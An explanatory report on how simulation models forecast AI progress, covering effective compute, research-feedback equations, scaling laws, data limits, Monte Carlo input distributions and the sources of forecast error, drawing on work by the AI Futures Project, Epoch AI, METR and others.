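# How far ahead simulation models can forecast AI progress

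## What a simulation forecast of AI progress is, and what can make it wrong

To make a simulation forecast of AI progress, a forecaster writes equations for what drives progress (money for chips, the price of chips, the number of researchers, the help those researchers get from AI), sets starting values, and has a computer work out each month or year from the one before. The result is a curve of some measure of capability, and usually a date when the curve reaches a chosen level, such as AI that can do all the programming at an AI company. A forecast's lead time is how many years ahead it reaches.

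*AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, traces this kind of forecast back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI in 2010. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model then added the effect of AI on AI research. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and put an interactive version online, which it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. *GATE* (2025) links a similar model to investment and growth in the whole economy. The AI Futures Project dropped the comparison with the brain and worked from the measured performance of AI systems.

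Most of these models measure progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses investment and hardware prices to calculate the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) available for training in a given year, then adjusts that number for better algorithms. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed capability falls each year. For example, if a developer uses four times as much computation as last year and algorithms have improved threefold, effective compute has risen twelvefold, slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Combining hardware and algorithms in a single measure is convenient but may not be right. By August 2026, AI Futures Project thought the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems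 increasingly fraught".

Research feedback is the loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Davidson's model and *GATE* split research into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI takes over a larger share of these tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute rise faster still. Without this loop, and with budgets growing steadily, extrapolating past trends would work nearly as well as a simulation. Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures, which slows research. Whether simulated progress keeps accelerating or slows down depends largely on which of the two effects is stronger.

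Nobody knows the right inputs, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws each input at random from a stated range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The resulting dates form the forecast's probability distribution, which can be no more reliable than the input ranges. The AI Futures Model's developers say that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

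### Other ways to forecast the same thing

The simplest alternative to a simulation is to extend a trend line. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their task horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A forecaster can plot task horizon against date on a logarithmic scale and extend the line to estimate when it will reach a month or a year. This works as long as the causes of the trend continue as before. A simulation can account for possible changes in those causes, such as a tighter chip supply or AI taking over part of the research. The two methods aren't independent, though. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model still relied on METR's trend up to the point where AI automates coding, so an error in that trend would carry over into the simulation.

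Expert surveys collect judgements without modelling the mechanism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the authors checked it.) The median answer for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey one year earlier. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, although one might expect it to follow the first milestone fairly soon. Answers that depend so much on wording are hard to treat as measurements of anything very stable.

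A forecasting tournament asks many people the same questions and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. Pooled forecasts do well on short-term, well-specified questions, and Sarma and colleagues point to the good record of Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' forecasts. Forecasts about advanced AI can't be scored until the outcomes are known, which could take decades. Debate doesn't seem to be a substitute for scoring. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters with strong records on short-term questions spent months debating with specialists, but the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk.

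A narrative scenario is a story with dated events. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, scrapped the draft, rewrote it, and gave it two endings. A story can include things that the equations leave out, such as how a government reacts to what a company has built. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Eli Lifland, a co-author, made a similar point about the AI's goal in the story. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalled that the team put perhaps 10% or 20% on that particular goal.

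In practice, forecasters combine these methods. The December 2025 model's median date for full coding automation was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 by judgement, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found and because it left out possible data shortages. A date attributed to a model may therefore be the model's output or a forecast its author adjusted by judgement.

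### Forecasting a quantity and forecasting a date

A forecast can be of a quantity, such as the effective compute of the largest training run in 2028, or of a date. Forecasting a date also requires a threshold, which is often the weakest part of the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that he was unsure whether automating coding would require a task horizon of one month or of 100 years, at 80% success. The second threshold is 1,200 times the first, or just over ten doublings. Those doublings would take about three and a half years if the task horizon doubles every four months, and nearly seven if it doubles every eight, so two people who agree on all the data and the whole curve can still disagree by years about the date.

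This happens among real forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect advanced AI to arrive late without expecting slow improvement on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress toward advanced AI. Still, the two beliefs tend to go together. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also forecast higher scores.

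Forecast distributions over dates have a long tail of late dates, because slow growth can delay an event indefinitely but fast growth can't bring it forward past today. The most likely year (the mode) therefore falls well before the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For *AI 2027*, the mode was 2027, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspapers that compared the old mode with a newer date based on medians, which made the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was. Setting every input in a model to its median gives a third date, which may differ from the median of the Monte Carlo runs.

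### Five sources of error

In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a simplified model that can be worked out by hand. For its three inputs, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the amount by which this speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that AI can replace the programmers once the speed-up reaches 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. With these inputs, the model forecasts automated coding in the spring of 2028. The forecast can fail in five ways.

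1. The starting state can be wrong, because nobody has measured today's speed-up well: a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, and an internal survey at Anthropic gave 4. Starting from 4 shortens the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.04 lengthens it to 44.

2. The parameters can be wrong: Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling every three and a half months, which makes the wait 15 months. Not knowing the right numbers to put in the equations is parameter uncertainty, and Monte Carlo runs are the usual way to explore it.

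3. The equations can be wrong, since the excess need not keep doubling at a steady rate: it might slow as easy gains run out, or quicken as AI takes over more of the research. This is structural error, the error that would remain even with the best possible numbers.

4. Random shocks can throw progress off course, for instance a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, or a training method that nobody saw coming. A modeller can give such events a probability for each year, but which of them will happen, and when, stays unknown.

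5. People can respond to the forecast: a government that believes in 21 months may restrict training, and a company that believes in it may hurry. The AI Futures Project now sets this aside by forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave its date untested.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially while the motion stays within bounds. If AI progress were chaotic, a small mistake about today's state would eventually spoil the forecast, even with perfect equations and parameters. Non-ergodicity concerns shocks and human choices. A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories. When a process is not ergodic, the average of ten thousand Monte Carlo runs may be a poor guide to the single history that people live through.

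Forecasts can also be wrong because of plain mistakes in the equations, which have already shifted forecasts by years. With median inputs, one version of the model behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a system somewhat stronger than one that only replaces the programmers. Its replacement, published eight months after the scenario, gave December 2031. AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to overestimating how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, partly because the old equations ignored diminishing returns and partly because of a bug. Another year came from leaving out the computation that experiments use. These corrections changed the group's views more than the new evidence about AI did.

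### Why the lead time matters

Forecasters' ranges for when advanced AI will arrive run from a few years to many decades away. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% by 2085, so the middle 80% of his probability covered almost 58 years. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead gave the same milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves 20% for anything later. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for AI that transforms the world. He also looked at a set of published estimates from 2023, and every one had an 80% range at least 50 years wide.

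The median forecast can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, after three months of new data and some changed estimates.

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

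So an estimate of the starting state moved the forecast a long way. Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the new forecast went in the right direction but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under half. He added that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

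No simulation's headline date has arrived yet, so results can't show who is right. Moravec's date of 2010 has passed, but it came from a simple comparison of computing power rather than a simulation. Cotra's median was 2050, Davidson's original settings gave 2040, and *GATE* with median inputs gives 2034. Modellers also tend to change the inputs long before the date arrives. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so its 2040 forecast may never be properly tested. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

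Without a track record to rely on, AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. On that basis, it was willing to extend METR's trend for at least the next few years, but certainly not to extend it confidently for thirty. Its Monte Carlo runs nevertheless continue into the 2050s and beyond, and it accepts that the further they go, the more likely reality is to depart dramatically from the model.

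## Building the model from compute, data and research

Anyone who simulates AI progress has to make the same few decisions in roughly the same order, starting with what to forecast. Much of the disagreement over dates in published forecasts comes from these decisions.

### Choosing the target

Cotra's Biological Anchors report aimed at transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can put such an impact straight into an equation about chips, so she replaced it with a quantity of computation: the FLOP needed to train a system that capable with the algorithms of 2020. Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Someone who has lived for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, has therefore used about 10^24 FLOP, and the lowest of her anchors started from that figure. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP,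 was the computation of all the nervous systems in the course of evolution. The estimates to which she gave most weight lay in between and came from a product of three terms:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

She based the first term on the brain, and the number of examples on experiments in which larger neural networks needed more of them. Nobody knew much about the middle term, the time a network takes to get feedback on what it did. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company may not get it for years. She considered values from one second to 10^9 seconds, and that range alone spreads the answer over nine orders of magnitude.

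To get a date, she multiplied the amount a developer would be willing to spend by the FLOP per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms, then looked for the year in which the product passed the requirement. She set all three as curves over time that the simulated AI could not change, so her model had no research feedback.

Davidson's model and *GATE* base the requirement on the same comparison with the brain, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out, but they replace the single endpoint with the share of tasks AI can do. Davidson's milestones, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, are AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, with each task weighted by its share of output in 2020. The median date for full automation in his Monte Carlo runs was 2045. The median gap between the two milestones was 3.6 years, given that full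 automation happens before 2100. The partial milestone makes the model easier to check, because the effects of AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work should appear in economic statistics before full automation.

The AI Futures Project chose a nearer and narrower target, called the Automated Coder. Its working definition is an AI that, working alone in today's company on 5% of its compute, would get as much coding done as the human programmers would without any AI. The group estimates how much effective compute this takes from METR's task horizon and, since August 2026, from two more measures, the speed-up that programmers get from AI and the annual revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

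All three measures led to similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because largely the same equations determine how fast effective compute grows in each case, and an error in them would shift all three dates together. The measures help set only how much effective compute the milestone requires. The developers also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured parameter values that confirmed what they already believed.

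A forecast anchored to the brain needs no data on how well AI performs, which was a real advantage in 2020. A forecast based on a measured trend is closer to the evidence, but it gives a date only for the thing measured. Extending it to other abilities takes a further step, and the AI Futures Project describes its own step from AI research skills to general capabilities as very rough.

### Choosing what to track

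State variables are the numbers that the simulation carries forward from one step to the next. The two that matter most are C, the physical computation available per year, and S, software efficiency. S starts at 1 and measures how many FLOPs it would have taken at the start of the simulation to do what one FLOP does now. Effective compute is E = C × S.

*GATE* also tracks hardware efficiency, H, the FLOP per year that a dollar buys. It keeps hardware and software apart because better software improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs improve only the chips that people buy from then on. As long as the stock of chips is far from physical limits, effective compute changes like this:

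dE/dt = E × (growth rate of S) − δE + I × H × S

Here I is the rate of investment in new chips and δ is the rate at which old ones wear out or become obsolete, about 30% a year. If software improves threefold a year, its continuous growth rate is ln 3, or 1.10. Subtracting 0.30 for depreciation leaves 0.80, so effective compute would grow 2.2-fold in a year even if nobody bought new chips.

The modeller also has to divide the compute among its uses. In *GATE*, an imaginary social planner splits it between training new systems and running existing ones to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner foresees the future perfectly. Unlike a fixed spending curve, this lets investment respond to what AI makes possible, but no real investor has such foresight. Epoch AI therefore offers an optional version in which investors are uncertain and learn over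 time. The AI Futures Project instead assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and running AI coders.

Models also differ in whether they account for the time training takes. *GATE* adds compute to the largest training run continuously, on the grounds that when budgets grow exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total. The AI Futures Project dropped a similar simplification in August 2026. Its simulation now includes the leading system's training run, because a better algorithm doesn't improve capability until someone trains a system with it. This change made very fast progress after coding automation less likely in the simulation.

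### Making the quantities grow

The easiest way to model compute is to draw its growth curve by hand. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), an eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa, assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, with growth then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The AI Futures Project also enters compute as a curve. *GATE* instead derives compute growth from investment and assumes that the cost of expanding rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. A chip factory takes roughly two years from the start of construction to production, so extra money can't quickly buy many more chips.

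For software, nearly everyone uses a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R is research effort. The exponent λ reflects that doubling the effort doesn't usually double progress, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, R^λ / S^β. With β = 0.5, a hundredfold gain in software efficiency cuts the growth rate to a tenth unless research effort rises. Developers kept adding researchers and chips to achieve steady progress in the past, so that record isn't evidence that progress is easy to sustain.

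*GATE* has ceilings on both hardware and software. As S approaches its maximum, its growth rate shrinks in proportion to the distance left on a logarithmic scale, so the rate has fallen by half when software is halfway to the ceiling on that scale. Nobody knows where the software ceiling is. *GATE* also limits usable compute by the heat it would release, but that limit, 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, is too remote to matter for the next decade.

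Deciding what to count as research effort is harder. *GATE* measures it in money, so it doesn't have to specify whether people or AI systems do the work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) counts only the compute used for experiments, mainly because this simplifies the algebra, but also because a shortage of compute might plausibly be what limits research. Under this assumption, software's long-run growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. A slowdown in chips would then slow progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms.

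Kwa and the AI Futures Project count both labour, L, and compute, but they combine them differently. Kwa multiplies them (a Cobb-Douglas function):

R = L^α × C^ζ

The AI Futures Project uses a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), as Davidson did before it:

R = (a C^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how well one input can substitute for the other. When it is negative, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. If labour and compute start out equal and carry equal weight, then with ρ = −2 and compute fixed, unlimited labour would raise research effort only 1.4-fold. With ρ = −0.155, the AI Futures Project's median for coding labour and experiment compute, the limit is about 87-fold. The group's own 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research ran from 2-fold to 201-fold.

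The Cobb-Douglas form has no such limit, so infinite compute with a handful of researchers would bring infinitely fast progress. Lifland considers this implausible. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the years he wants to forecast, so the choice of form hardly affects his results. That seems right for a forecast that stops when AI does nearly all the research, but it is less convincing for one that continues well beyond that point, because the ratio changes most in the fastest runs.

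### From effective compute to capability

The next step is to translate effective compute into work that AI can do. In *GATE* the share of tasks that AI can automate, f, stays at its initial value f₀ until effective compute comes within a set distance of the full requirement, T. It then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log E − log E₁) / (log T − log E₁)

E₁ is the level at which further automation begins. If T is 10^36 FLOP and E₁ is four orders of magnitude lower, automation begins to rise at 10^32 FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that automates another quarter of the tasks that were left at the start. Epoch AI chooses f₀ so that the model's spending on compute, as a share of the economy, matches the real figure.

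The E in this formula combines training compute with the compute used to run the system, because a system can do better on a hard problem if it has longer to work on it. *GATE* multiplies training compute by i^(1/m), where i is the extra compute used in running the system and m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in running compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. This holds only over a few orders of magnitude, so a small model can't become arbitrarily capable by running for longer.

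Kwa and the AI Futures Project use an S-shaped logistic curve instead of a straight line. In Kwa's version:

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × (ln E − ln E½)))

E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed at which capability turns into automation. Kwa guesses that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

The two shapes differ most near full automation. In *GATE*, the last 1% of tasks is no harder to automate than any other 1%. On Kwa's curve, with v = 0.5, going from 50% to 99% takes a nearly 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another hundredfold. The curve never reaches 100%, which Kwa chose to be conservative. The AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding task, so its curve approaches 105% and passes 100% at a finite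 level of effective compute. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

### Closing the loop

Research feedback enters the model when f changes R. If AI does a share f of the research tasks in almost no time, and all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people. That is twice as many at 50% automation, ten times as many at 90%, and a hundred times as many at 99%. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

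Progress speeds up by much less than these multiples. Extra people get in each other's way and still have to wait for experiments to finish. Kwa's ranges imply an α of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. With α = 0.25 and the same amount of compute, a hundredfold increase in labour only about triples research effort. Feedback can become explosive only if something else grows too, and what that is differs between models.

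Davidson's model includes most of the economy in its feedback loop. It has three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and the current level of automation, and the results determine how much capital, compute and automation there will be at the next step. Population and general productivity follow curves set outside the model. The simulation also has a "wake-up" year, when investors notice the economic potential of AI and start to spend more on it.

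*GATE* also models the economy. Automating tasks raises output, some of the extra output is invested in chips and research, and these make further automation possible. Tasks that still need people hold back the whole economy, as do inputs that investment can't increase, such as land. The model leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. Including the economy matters for forecasts ten or twenty years ahead, because over that period the budget for AI depends on what AI has already earned. Including it also adds many more equations that could be wrong.

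The AI Futures Project confines the loop to a single company's software research. Its equation for software is:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × taste × experiment throughput

The CES function above combines coding labour and compute to give throughput. Taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The same equations apply throughout, but the simulation passes through three stages. In the first, AI gradually takes over coding, and throughput rises until a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back. In the second, AI's taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, progress depends mainly on how fast taste keeps improving.

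The third stage explodes if m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, is greater than β. With compute fixed, a doubling of S multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^m through better taste and divides it by 2^β because ideas have become harder to find. So if m is greater than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with no extra chips or coding. In the runs with Lifland's December 2025 inputs, m was greater than β 38% of the time. With his median inputs it was smaller, and each doubling would have taken 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving.

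These results depend on how much a researcher, human or AI, gets out of each experiment, which people have barely begun to measure. In the December version, the very best human researchers get 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. Lifland raised this to 4 in August 2026 because of an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. In the model, AI moves up the same scale as effective compute grows, and the modellers extend the curve past the human range but slow it near an assumed limit. Even among humans, part of the evidence for the scale's shape is a survey with twelve respondents.

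The narrow focus makes sense because a company can change its software in weeks, while new chip factories take years. But if progress after coding automation takes several years, the missing hardware loop begins to matter. The forecasters adjust for it by hand. Brendan Halstead randomly assigned each of his August 2026 runs a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, on the time between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

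### Where data comes in

The amount of computation in a training run depends on both the size of the system and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, worked out how to balance the two in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 language models and fitted this scaling law to the results:

loss = L₀ + A / N^a + B / D^b

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. L₀, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain with infinite parameters and data. The fitted exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and a given amount of compute yields the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Data therefore has to grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred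 times the compute requires ten times the text.

The supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that developers can train on the same text about four times with little loss of value. Four passes raise the compute limit sixteenfold, which adds two years if training runs grow fourfold a year. So a shortage of text, if it matters, would come within the lead time of nearly every forecast discussed so far.

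According to the scaling law, adding more text of the same kind to a stock of 300 trillion tokens would reduce loss very little. At that size the data term, B / D^b, is about 0.04, or about 0.01 with the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who refitted the law after finding problems with the original estimates. But both figures extrapolate far beyond the original experiments, whose largest dataset had about 500 billion tokens, a six-hundredth of the stock. Nobody has a dependable way to predict how much a small reduction in loss would improve a model's ability to do a month of programming, either.

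Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes, is useful for training mainly when something can separate the good from the bad, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked, so developers need tasks with checkable results more than they need text. In mathematics and programming, developers can largely use compute to produce the data they need. Data could remain a limit for a long time in work where success takes months to show, or where people disagree about what success is.

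Reinforcement learning also makes recent trends harder to extend. Kokotajlo thinks task horizons have grown faster since 2024 because companies began using far more compute for reinforcement learning. If it starts at 1% of a training budget, it can grow a hundredfold before it takes up the whole budget, but after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does. In December 2025, he expected the trend to fall back towards its long-run average at about that time, but AI Futures Project reported that newly tested systems were still on the faster trend as of April 2026.

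None of the four models includes a stock of data that can run out. In Biological Anchors, the number of training examples raises the compute requirement, but the examples are always available. Davidson's production functions have no data input. GATE leaves out the availability and quality of data, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In the AI Futures Model, data improves in proportion to algorithms. The omission is easiest to defend for forecasts of coding, where tests can check the results.

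### How fast the inputs are growing

Estimates of compute growth depend on which compute is counted. Epoch AI found that compute in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Kwa's figure of 2.6-fold a year is lower, but the two needn't conflict if his curve represents all of a developer's compute. The largest run can grow faster than total compute for a few years if the developer gives it a growing share of its chips. Once that share stops growing, the run can grow only as fast as the total.

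Algorithmic progress is harder to estimate. *GATE* cites studies in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 9 to 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues, one of its sources, put the halving time at about 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Kwa uses a starting rate of fivefold a year in January 2026 and describes his inputs as basically educated guesses.

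| Input | Yearly factor | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, largest training runs | 4 to 5 | Epoch AI, trend to 2024 |
| Compute, in Kwa's model | 2.6 | METR, assumed until 2029 |
| Software, several kinds of AI | 1.7 to 2.5 | Studies cited in *GATE* |
| Software, language models | 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3) | Ho and colleagues |
| Software, early 2026 | 5 | METR, assumed |

Multiplying Kwa's two figures gives a 13-fold gain in effective compute each year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. The lowest and highest numbers in the table give gains of 4.4-fold and about 26-fold. Part of this spread comes from the concept of software efficiency itself, which may have no single value because some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. *GATE* lists this among its limitations.

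METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

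A capability index doesn't measure software efficiency, so the 1.9 figure needs converting before it goes into a model. The AI Futures Project converts between the two by assuming that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds a fixed number of points. On that assumption, if the index rises 1.9 times as fast, a tenfold yearly gain in effective compute becomes an eightyfold one. Anthropic's algorithms may be improving at something like that pace, or the conversion may no longer hold.

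### Two toy models

Two much smaller models capture the main difference between simulations with and without feedback, and they are simple enough to solve by hand. In the first, growth is steady. If the target is G orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then

years to target = G / log10(g)

With G = 6 and g = 5, the model gives 8.6 years. A yearly factor of 5 is near the bottom of current estimates and would fit software improving threefold and compute growing about 1.7-fold each year. Biological Anchors is essentially this model with a probability distribution for G and a g that changes over time.

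The second model has feedback in software alone:

dS/dt = k S^(1 + e)

S starts at 1. The constant k is 1.10 per year, so software initially improves at a rate of threefold a year. The exponent e sets the strength of the feedback. When e is zero, growth stays exponential at threefold a year. When e is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. When e is positive, S becomes infinite after 1/(e k) years, which is 9.1 years for e = 0.1.

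In the model, software efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date because each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The first takes 7.3 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 9.1 years. Growth speeds up gradually for most of that time. Software efficiency grows 3.2-fold in the first year, against 3-fold without feedback. After five years the gain is about 2,900-fold instead of 243-fold, and a million-fold gain takes 6.8 years instead of 12.6.

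The exponent e comes from Jones's equation. Suppose AIs running on a fixed number of chips do all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes dS/dt = k S^(1 + λ − β). Thus e = λ − β, the returns to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the ratio of the two, r = λ/β, at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With β = 0.5, the median corresponds to e = 0.1. The range spans r = 1, where e changes sign. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate after the initial boost from automation.

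Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the date when the toy model reaches infinity only tells us that its equation must fail by then. Before that date, progress would be limited by a ceiling like the one in *GATE*, or by the time it takes to run experiments and train new systems. In the toy model, AI also does all the research from the first day. People still do a large part of it, so the model's timeline should start when they no longer do.

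## Putting ranges on the inputs and seeing how error grows

The steady-growth toy model gave a single answer, 8.6 years, because each input had a single value. Effective compute had six orders of magnitude still to grow (G = 6) and grew fivefold each year. With a yearly factor of 3, the model gives 12.6 years, and with a factor of 10 it gives 6.0. Current estimates of the factor range from about 4.4 to 26, which gives between 4.2 and 9.3 years. G is at least as uncertain. The model gives nearly 17 years with G = 8 and a factor of 3, and four years with G = 4 and a factor of 10.

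Unlike a list of extremes, Monte Carlo runs can show how likely each extreme is, but only if the modeller has made sensible assumptions about how the inputs are distributed and how they vary together.

### Choosing the distributions

Modellers usually put growth factors on a logarithmic scale because errors in them multiply. A forecaster whose best guess is 5, give or take a factor of 1.5, should consider a value below 3.3 about as likely as one above 7.5. A log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, meets this condition. When the evidence supports only a lowest and a highest value, modellers often use a uniform or log-uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly between the two on the ordinary or the logarithmic scale. Kwa's model uses triangular distributions, which fall to zero at both ends. His range for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to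 find, stops at 1, so his runs never include a β of 1.1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used several of these shapes in one model. He asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. He pooled four published estimates for efficiency (the research output AI gets from a unit of compute) into a log-normal distribution with a median gain of 2.5-fold a year and a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He used METR's own confidence interval for the growth of task horizons. His best guess for how well one research task can substitute for another was 0.61, and he drew values uniformly between 0 and 0.83.

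The middle of that last range is about 0.42, so nearly three quarters of the draws have less substitution than his best guess. Another input's range also centres below its best guess. As a result, one of the two quantities that decide the outcome in his model has a median of 2.01 over all the draws, compared with 3.45 when every input is at its best guess. A modeller can easily shift a forecast this way without meaning to.

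Kwa took his ranges from other forecasting models and from "asking around", and spent about 15 hours on the whole project. That is fine for a quick check, as he says himself. But when models share inputs, their agreement on a date is weaker evidence for that date than it seems.

### Drawing inputs that go together

The easiest way to run a simulation is to draw every input independently, as both Kwa and Tadepalli did. To make two normally distributed inputs correlate, take two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂. Use z₁ for one input, and for the other use

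ρ z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂

where ρ is the correlation. Then multiply each by its input's standard deviation and add its mean. For log-normal inputs, do all this with the logarithms.

Suppose the yearly growth of compute and the yearly growth of software each have a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude. Growth in effective compute is their sum, and its variance is

σ_c² + σ_s² + 2ρ σ_c σ_s

where σ_c and σ_s are the two standard deviations. If the inputs are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.21, which comes to 2.1 orders of magnitude over ten years. If ρ = 1 it comes to 3 orders of magnitude, and if ρ = −1 the errors cancel completely.

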